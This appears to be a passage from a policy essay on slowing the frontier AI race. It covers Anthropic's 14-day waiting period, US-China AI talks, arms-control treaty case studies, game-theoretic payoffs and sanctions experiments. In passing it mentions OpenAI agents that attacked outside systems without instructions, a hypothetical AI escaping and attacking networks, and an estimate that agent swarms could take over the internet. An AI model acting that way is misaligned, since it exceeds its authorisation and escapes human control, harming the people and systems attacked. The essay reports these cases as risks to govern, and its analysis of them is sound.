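The AI Futures Project estimated how much time the steps would gain, using its model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. According to Lifland, the median estimate was that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thought slightly too low. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. A waiting period has a larger effect if a company applies it to one model after another.

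In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
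| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians, and the last is from Gould and Bostock. Both estimates rest on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

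Even the 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year, while Amodei had argued for an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September Häggström thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after the second essay. Häggström optimistically supposes that AI needs six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a critical level, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

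Lifland was less dismissive, calling the 14-day wait non-negligible and useful practice for longer waits. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that besides delaying a training run, Anthropic was moving many researchers away from capabilities work. The published estimates of the training delay and the waiting periods do not measure the effect of those transfers.

Amodei could be right that six weeks is very substantial even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a company that releases its next model six weeks late gives up half its lead. Dangerous capabilities may still arrive almost as soon as before, because the company continues its research and its rivals have not slowed. A company acting alone can therefore give up a lot for a small public benefit.

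Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will sometimes hold back a little without waiting for others, but not that it would accept a serious loss. Anthropic had selfish reasons for part of the delay, since better security protects its own property and better alignment makes its products more reliable. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks before, rose about 8 percent early that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect these steps to make the company lose the race.

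### Can one company pull the others upward?

Amodei has long defended Anthropic's place at the frontier as part of a "race to the top". A company that develops AI carefully, he argues, can publish safety methods for others to use. Its practices also attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices or lose recruits. In the second essay, Amodei distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. The aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use something like market forces to spread them.

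Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

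The order in which companies published their safety frameworks fits the argument. Anthropic released its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But governments were also pressing companies for such policies, first at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and then in Seoul, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed. Amodei's evidence about hiring is his own account, and it is more about other companies' interest in a practice than about what they later did.

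Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a job candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic might cite a practice that had little to do with their decision, which would give the rejected company a false idea of what recruits value. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

In the running example, rewards for good behaviour would have to be very large to change the race itself. Say winning the race is worth 1, and a side that holds back gains recruits and customers worth b, whatever its rival does. At a 5 percent risk of losing control, this reward turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if b is more than 0.5. For restraint to be better even against a rival that keeps racing, b has to be more than 0.95, or more than 0.85 if the risk is 15 percent. A reputation for safety is unlikely to be worth nearly that much. But it could easily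 be worth enough to justify publishing a risk report or admitting an auditor, which may be why companies have copied such practices much more readily than they have slowed down.

The most serious objection to the race to the top, which Amodei partly concedes, is that a company that stays ahead also accelerates the whole field. The strategy works better for the leading company because it has more influence on the others. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and points to times when it gave up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's racing induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If the best current safety practices are still badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the safety gains don't make up for the faster race. Amodei himself says a company can have some of the same influence from second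 place.

Nobody has measured the two effects against each other. That would require estimating how much slower AI would have advanced without Anthropic and how much worse other companies' safety would have been. The 14-day wait offers a smaller test. If setting an example works as well as Amodei believes, other frontier companies should soon adopt waiting periods too, preferably ones outsiders can check.

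Companies can also follow bad examples. OpenAI's 2025 clause lets it relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release, and Kaplan explained Anthropic's weaker pause commitment by pointing to competitors.

### What governments have promised one another

In September 2026, when Trump hosted Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The arrangement commits the two governments to talk but not to limit anything. Each government decides what to report, and neither has announced a penalty for failing to report.

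A hotline is useful when both sides want to share information. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, American officials could explain that it was an accident before China retaliated. Each side might also learn from the other's failures. But a government secretly breaking an agreement would not report itself, so the hotline cannot replace inspection.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front", Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this.

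An unwritten promise may still influence officials who heard it, but it gives the other side little to rely on. The two governments can later disagree about what was said, and they have no text that defines a military decision or what it means for a human to be involved. The United States and China have put a narrower promise in writing before. In November 2024, the White House's statement on a meeting between President Biden and President Xi recorded their agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. There were no inspectors to check that promise either, but it was specific enough that a breach would be recognisable.

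Even a precise rule about military decisions would not slow the race to build more capable AI, because a country could keep a human in charge of every weapon and still train models as fast as possible. Incident reporting would not slow it either. These promises may be easier to make because they don't affect each side's position in the race, and they might help officials learn to work together on harder ones.

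Wider efforts are at an earlier stage. The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September, and the signatories of the Government.nl declaration cite it as part of their groundwork. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He cannot oblige them to do so, and they have yet to agree on what the framework would require, who would oversee it or what would happen to a country that ignored it. If countries meet the deadline, the framework will be ready in November 2027. In September 2026, Amodei estimated that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which would be before then, between March and September 2027.

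## What do arms-control treaties show?

Governments have made far more agreements about weapons than about AI, and have had a century to keep or break them. Six cases show where restraint has tended to fail, but they can't prove which features of a treaty matter, because each case differs from the others in many ways at once.

| Treaty | Parties that mattered most | What it limited | How members checked | Who defected | How others responded |
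|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Five naval powers | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Published figures, naval attachés | Japan, which built oversized cruisers and then left | They raised their own limits and rearmed |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | The US and the Soviet Union | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union, in secret | Accusations, later private pressure |
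| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Eight states with declared stocks, mainly the US and Russia | All chemical weapons | International inspectors | Syria; Britain also accuses Russia | Air strikes, expulsion of diplomats, loss of voting rights |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | A few dozen states able to build a bomb | The spread of nuclear weapons | International inspectors | Iraq, Libya, North Korea and a few others | Sanctions, negotiation, force |
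| US–Russian nuclear limits (1972–2026) | Two | Long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, inspections, data exchanges | Russia | The US complained, then stopped sharing data too |
| Ottawa Treaty (1997) | States with hostile neighbours | Anti-personnel landmines | Members' own reports | Five European states left; Ukraine "suspended" it | An expression of regret |

### Five navies

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and naming the British and Japanese ships to be scrapped too. By February 1922 those three countries, France and Italy had agreed to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships. The United States and Britain could each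 keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They also stopped laying down most new capital ships for ten years.

Japan had asked for seven-tenths of the American total. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for six-tenths. Japan accepted that figure, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

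Nobody inspected the shipyards, but a battleship took years to build and foreign attachés could watch the work, so no country could secretly build a fleet of them. A ship's weight was harder to judge, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers well above the 10,000 tons the treaty allowed.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies competed by building cruisers instead of battleships. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop this. The 1930 London Naval Treaty allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, but France and Italy did not accept its cruiser limits. The United States and the Soviet Union repeated the pattern in 1972, when they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both then fitted several warheads to a missile. An AI agreement that limited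 only the size of training runs could similarly push companies to spend more on better algorithms or on running finished models for longer.

Japan's naval officers resented the lower ratio, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Under the treaty's terms, one country's notice ended the limits for all five at the end of 1936. Such a clause should deter withdrawal, but it failed here because Japan's navy had come to prefer an unlimited race.

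In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old treaty limit, and kept its size secret. Japan's leaders had misjudged who gained from the treaty. Its ratio had been restraining the United States, which had far more industry than Japan. In 1940 Congress authorised a 70 percent expansion of the US navy.

### Two bans, one with inspectors

President Nixon unilaterally ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975, then banned its members from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but a member that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

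The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. The best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

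Pasechnik's defection came 14 years, or about 56 quarters, after the treaty entered into force. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, an agreement could survive a detection lag of at most six quarters. The ban lasted anyway because American restraint did not depend on Soviet restraint. Nixon's advisers thought that germ weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, and that they might help poorer countries catch up. AI developers are unlikely to think the same of a more capable model.

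Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but they might not have ended such a large programme, which had other supporters. The treaty's members spent six years negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing commercial and biodefence secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between verification and secrecy.

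The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has inspectors. It has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. The treaty sorts chemicals into lists, with the tightest limits on those that have almost no peaceful use. Factories can still make common industrial chemicals if they report them and accept inspections. The treaty also restricts trade with non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol did. Before the US Senate voted on it in 1997, the American chemical industry lobbied for it, warning that staying out could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports.

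Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons between them, and the United States and Russia held more than 90 percent of that. Inspectors watched the destruction, so members could see the stocks shrinking. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline, but no member treated the delay as a reason to rearm.

Inspectors had much less success with weapons that members hid. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators blamed the Syrian government. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase, and Russia vetoed an extension of the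 investigators' mandate. The convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. Six months later, someone used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

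The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, has done better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none, but its inspectors also had an easier job. Producing thousands of tonnes of nerve agent requires tanks and factories, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a small sample. Inspectors of AI development would face both situations, because a data centre for frontier training is as hard to hide as a chemical plant, while a better algorithm is easier to hide than a vial of germs.

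### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, treats its members unequally. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them while working towards disarmament. The others promised never to acquire any and would get help with civilian nuclear technology in return. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, many countries without the bomb called this unfair, and Argentina described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed". About 190 countries joined anyway. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

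Only North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in its first 50 years, and *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that no country managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That is a strong record, but the second claim is a little generous, because North Korea began its weapons work while it was a member. It joined in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992, who soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it announced that it would leave, but it suspended the decision the day before it took effect and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States. After that deal collapsed, it left in January 2003, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. The treaty required only three months' notice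 before North Korea could leave and finish the work outside it.

Iraq hid its programme more successfully. Inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared, while secret work went on elsewhere, some of it nearby. They learned the extent of the secret work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Members responded by drafting an additional agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors ask for access to undeclared sites, although no member has to sign it. Libya also ran a secret programme until 2003, and the IAEA found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement in 2005. Most of the other members have apparently kept their promise.

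In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be part of the reason, but so may American alliances, the cost of a bomb, and the fact that many governments never wanted one.

### Would they have held back anyway?

Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 do, and that each of those 20 has a 10 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year. All 80 uninterested countries and ten of the others then join a treaty, and joining doesn't change any country's behaviour. On average, one of the 90 members (1.1 percent) and one of the ten outsiders (10 percent) will start a programme that year. Outsiders start programmes at nine times the rate of members, which makes members look more restrained even though the treaty had no effect.

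The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is hard to measure because countries that never wanted a bomb may be more likely to join, which is known as the selection problem. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of country that would look alike in the data. One never wanted a bomb and joined gladly. Another wanted one but joined under pressure from its allies and then found cheating too risky. In a third, new leaders wanted a bomb but found that leaving the treaty would reveal their plans. Only the first would have behaved the same way without the treaty. Researchers can't rely on asking countries which kind they are, because those that want a bomb have a strong reason to deny it.

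Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies, of which six linked NPT membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), they tried to reduce the selection problem by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then comparing members with non-members that had similar estimates and other measured characteristics. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a year was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members.

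Matching accounts only for factors that researchers can measure. If two countries have similar wealth, rivals and technology, but one joined the NPT because its leaders privately disliked nuclear weapons, the treaty's estimated effect will include the effect of that dislike. CSIS reports that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The exact figures could also change easily, because there have been few nuclear programmes and their dates are uncertain. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is the best statistical evidence that the NPT restrained its members, but the sixfold difference is probably a poor estimate of how much.

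South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s and ratified the NPT in 1975 under heavy American pressure. The treaty let it make a promise that others could check through inspections, but it might not have made that promise without the pressure, so the case doesn't settle how much the treaty itself contributed to restraint.

Scholars had the same argument about an International Monetary Fund rule that forbids restrictions on payments for ordinary trade. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen*, argued that researchers must account for the conditions that lead states to sign a treaty before crediting it with changing their behaviour. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and still hold them to it later. They also disputed von Stein's statistical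 method.

An AI treaty could be useful even if it only screened out parties unwilling to cooperate. In a stag hunt, where each party prefers to cooperate if the others do, this screening could give members the confidence they need in one another. It would not remove the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Screening also works only if the treaty requires something that unwilling parties would reject, and the White House accord required so little that even an opponent of a slowdown could sign it.

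### Two arsenals and a third

For most of the period from 1972 to 2026, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, had at least one agreement limiting their long-range nuclear forces. At first they checked compliance using satellites and other intelligence, and later treaties added inspections and detailed exchanges of data. The 1991 START treaty brought large cuts. The National Interest's *The Five Most Important Arms-Control Agreements* suggests that without the treaty, both governments might have put off the dirty and expensive work of dismantling old weapons.

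New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total. The total included launchers in reserve, so that neither side could keep a large stock ready to deploy at short notice. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). In early 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States responded by withholding its own.

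The limits nevertheless more or less held for another three years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), the US State Department judged, without inspections, that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, although it may have exceeded the warhead limit slightly during 2024.

One reason for this stability is that a state that cheats on a nuclear treaty gains little, and slowly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load bombers with stored weapons within days or weeks, but would need many months to put more warheads on its submarines and probably several years to reload 50 empty missile silos. If both sides used all their spare capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. Even then, each could retaliate after an attack. An AI developer that broke an agreement might gain much more before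 anyone noticed.

Responses to violations could also be slow. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by a separate 1987 treaty. It then spent five years pressing Russia to comply before leaving that treaty in 2019. The delay did not enable Russia to escape nuclear retaliation, but five years is far longer than any gap now separating frontier AI companies.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister said Russia would keep to the limits only while the United States did. This commitment is conditional on U.S. restraint, and there are no inspections or data exchanges to verify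 it.

American officials wanted a treaty that would also cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China has about 600 warheads and adds roughly 100 a year, so it could have more than 1,000 by 2030. It refuses to join disarmament talks until the United States and Russia have cut their forces. An agreement that froze arsenals at today's numbers would keep China permanently behind, as the Washington naval treaty's ratios would have kept Japan. A freeze on AI training would do the same, so China would probably want something in return, much as the NPT offered civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons.

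By late September 2026, the US and Russia had still not begun talks on a replacement treaty (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, The Moscow Times relayed a report that Russia, China and the US were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals (*Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use*, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik then reported that the three countries' leaders, meeting in Shenzhen, had agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). But on 20 November, Russia's deputy foreign minister saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks among the three, according to RT (*Рябков*, 2026). Governments can apparently agree that a danger is serious long before they can agree on numerical limits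 on weapons.

### A rival that never joined

In the mid-1990s, UN talks on landmines made little progress because every state had to agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in 14 months to sign a complete ban, and in December 1997, 122 countries did (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Without them, the others could write a short treaty with no exceptions, the opposite of the broad but shallow treaties Barrett describes.

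Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual report by the campaigners who pushed for the ban. They check one another's compliance mainly through self-reporting. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying stocks, in 2008 and 2010, and both still have mines. The treaty also influenced some non-members. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States stopped making new mines and for about three decades used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It sent some to Ukraine in 2024 and has since loosened its rules on mines.

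Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty that bans these mines. They wanted their armed forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border, according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025). The three Baltic countries left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Poland had finished destroying its stockpile only in 2016. It now plans to make new mines, but a deputy minister told the Associated Press, in *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026), that it would lay them only if a Russian attack became a realistic threat.

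Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. It also prevents a country at war from leaving, which may have given Russia's neighbours a reason to leave while still at peace. At their annual meeting that December, the members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this too weak, but the members had little else to threaten, and the five countries that left lost no trade or technology by doing so.

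The treaty did not collapse after the departures. It still had 162 members in December 2026, including Norway, which also borders Russia. A distant member loses almost nothing if Poland lays mines on its own border, so it has no reason to leave too. The five left because of the actions of Russia, a non-member. In an AI race, a non-member at the frontier threatens every member, however distant. A pause among American companies without China would be like a mine ban whose members all bordered Russia.

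### Companies, civilian uses and speed

Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas navies and missile forces belong to governments. Arms-control treaties can still regulate private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass laws that bind companies, and its inspectors have carried out thousands of inspections at industrial plants. But nerve gas was never an important product for the chemical industry, which could support the ban and go on selling everything else, whereas an AI company would have to slow development of its main product.

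Countries, too, give up more when they limit a technology that has civilian uses. Battleships were useful only for war. Nuclear power is closer to AI, because the NPT had to separate a useful technology from a dangerous use of it. Inspectors do this largely by accounting for uranium and plutonium, and they have long treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. The equivalent figure for AI would be an amount of computing power, which inspectors would have to keep lowering as algorithms improved.

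Treaties have rarely changed that quickly. After the Salisbury attack in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add the family of nerve agents used there to their lists, but the change took effect only in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. The convention itself had taken over a decade to negotiate and another four years to enter into force. Some treaties have been faster. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year, and the Ottawa Treaty took only 14 months because the countries most likely to object stayed away. An AI agreement between two governments could perhaps be as quick as New START, but even a year is as long as the American lead over China. Such an agreement would be more useful if it let a technical body change the limits without a new treaty.

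The supply of chips is the biggest advantage AI arms control has over nuclear arms control. More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium, and many have mined it, whereas nearly all new AI chips come from one company. Inspectors could therefore track new chips more easily than nuclear material, but this advantage doesn't extend to chips already in use.

### Is building it the same as firing it?

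People who find the nuclear comparison useful often argue that distrust alone does not rule out an AI treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply and still limited their most important weapons. Critics of the comparison reply that those limits worked because both sides kept enough weapons to retaliate. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties.

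One reason this might be so is Hunter Ash's objection that building a superintelligence is the same act as firing it. A country can deter its rival with nuclear missiles that stay in their silos. But if a rival secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, starting a project in response would be like starting to build a missile after the other side's missiles had launched. Another reason is Leopold Aschenbrenner's worry about "breakout". Doubling a nuclear arsenal takes years and changes little, whereas a few months of secret AI progress might be decisive.

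*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that building and firing may be the same for AI, but argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons still holds. A nuclear power refrains from firing because it expects to be destroyed in return. A developer could refrain from building because its own system might destroy it, even if its rival did nothing. The essay's example is the first atomic bomb. Scientists working on it feared for a time that it might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that the chance was very small. If the chance had been large, every country would have had reason not to build the bomb as long as the others held back too.

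An arsenal threatens a rival whether or not that rival is careful, and the rival's leaders can see the missiles. But the prospect of an accident deters only a developer that believes one is likely, so Ash's argument is strongest when the rival thinks the risk is low.

It also matters whether the loser's system could cause a disaster. The essay's main model assumes that the first superintelligence prevents any other, so only the winner's mistakes count. Its author adds in a comment that, without this assumption, each side might do best to hold back regardless of what the other did. In the running example, suppose each racer independently has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and either accident leaves both sides with a payoff of −9. If both race, the chance of disaster is about 28 percent and each side's expected payoff is −2.50. A side that holds back alone gets −2.20, so it should hold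 back even if its rival races. The essay finds the same pattern in nuclear war when both sides' retaliatory forces are perfectly safe from attack. If each racer's risk in the example is 5 percent, however, the race is still a prisoner's dilemma.

Training a current AI model and using it are only partly separate acts. Anthropic can train a model and then wait 14 days before using it for capabilities research, which is closer to keeping a missile in its silo. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems without instructions are closer to a missile that launches itself. An agreement can allow training and require evaluators to approve a model's use only if developers can keep the new model contained while they test it. Otherwise, the agreement has to stop the training run before it starts, when inspectors can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

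## Does coercion work better than voluntary commitment?

If an agreement has to prevent a training run, someone must be able to stop a developer that wants to go ahead. A voluntary commitment leaves the decision with the developer, while coercion either removes that choice or penalizes the developer for going ahead. The effect of coercion depends on who applies it.

| | Who could apply it | Effect on payoffs |
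|---|---|---|
| Law | A government, to every company in its country | Lowers T and P, because a company that races pays a fine whatever its rivals do |
| Sanctions or denied inputs | Countries that control chips, chipmaking machines or large markets | Lowers T and P, but only if the sanctions end when the target holds back |
| Sabotage or force | States with strong cyber or military forces | Lowers T for a side that races alone, and raises S for the side that held back |

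In the running example with a 5 percent risk of losing control, a fine above 0.95 made restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. A law also gives each company reason to expect restraint from the others, since they all face the same fine. But the fine has to be large compared with the prize. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company that spends hundreds of times as much on training a model.

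States can't fine one another, so they have to coerce by withholding something or damaging something. Withholding changes a country's choice only if it is conditional on that choice. If the United States did China the same harm whether China raced or held back, all four of China's payoffs would fall equally, and racing would be as attractive compared with holding back as it was before.

Sabotage can prevent a side from gaining by racing. At a 5 percent risk, a side that races alone gets 0.50, and a rival that holds back gets −1.40. If the rival could reliably wreck the racer's project before it was finished, holding back would be much less dangerous.

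### Who pays for the punishment?

Punishing someone usually harms the punisher too. A country that imposes sanctions loses trade, and one that attacks a data centre risks a war. The punishment benefits everyone who wants the rule kept, including those who did nothing, so each would rather leave the punishing to others. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

In the ten-party example, a party that stops holding back gains 4.5, so a penalty of 5 would be enough to make it hold back again. Each of the other nine would then gain 3. If a party loses 4 by imposing the penalty, none will do it alone for a single round of benefits, although the nine would gain 27 between them. If it loses only 2, any one of them would gain a net 1 by acting, but would gain 3 if another party acted first.

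Governments solve this problem at home by taxing everyone to fund courts and police. States have weaker remedies. They can choose punishments that pay for themselves, like the tariffs in Nordhaus's climate club, or punish members that fail to punish, as Trager and colleagues propose. They can also rely on one country with so much at stake that it will bear most of the burden. Bell et al. (2023) describe how the United States did this to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, using sanctions, deals and its influence over other countries' civilian nuclear programmes. They attribute its success mainly to American material power.

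### Would people choose to live under penalties?

In 2006 the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose between a group with penalties and a group without them. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment and repeats it on a larger scale.

Participants played in sets of 12 for 30 rounds. Each round, everyone chose one of the two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their group's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among that group's members. Everyone then got another 20 tokens. In the group with penalties, members could spend these on one another. Each token spent either added one token to another member's earnings or took three away.

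| | With penalties | Without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Chose this group in the first round | 37% | 63% |
| Chose this group in the last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution in the last round | 19.3 of 20 | 3.2 of 20 |
| Average earnings in the last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Most people at first avoided the group with penalties, which earned less in the early rounds. After about five rounds it earned more, and nearly everyone moved there.

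In a full group of 12, each token in the pot returned only 0.13 tokens to each member, so a punisher who spent one token got it back only if the target went on to contribute another 7.5. A selfish player would therefore have left punishing to others. About a fifth of the high contributors punished low contributors anyway, which was enough to make punishment effective.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five cities, the results met all their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64 percent of participants ended up in the group with penalties, and in Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings could have been due to chance. The initial avoidance of penalties did not recur, as more than half of the participants in every city chose the group with penalties in the first round.

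Two features of the experiment's design made penalties work better than they might among AI developers. First, people who stayed outside the group with penalties got nothing from its pot, so free riders could benefit only from one another's contributions. An AI developer that stays outside an agreement still benefits from the members' restraint and can take their customers. Second, participants couldn't take revenge on whoever had penalized them, because the order in which people appeared on the screen changed every round. When Nikos Nikiforakis let people punish their punishers in a 2008 experiment, participants became less willing to punish and cooperation fell. If the United States imposed sanctions on China, China would know who was responsible and could retaliate.

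### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, started a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets for reducing pollution and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a company for falling short.

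*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

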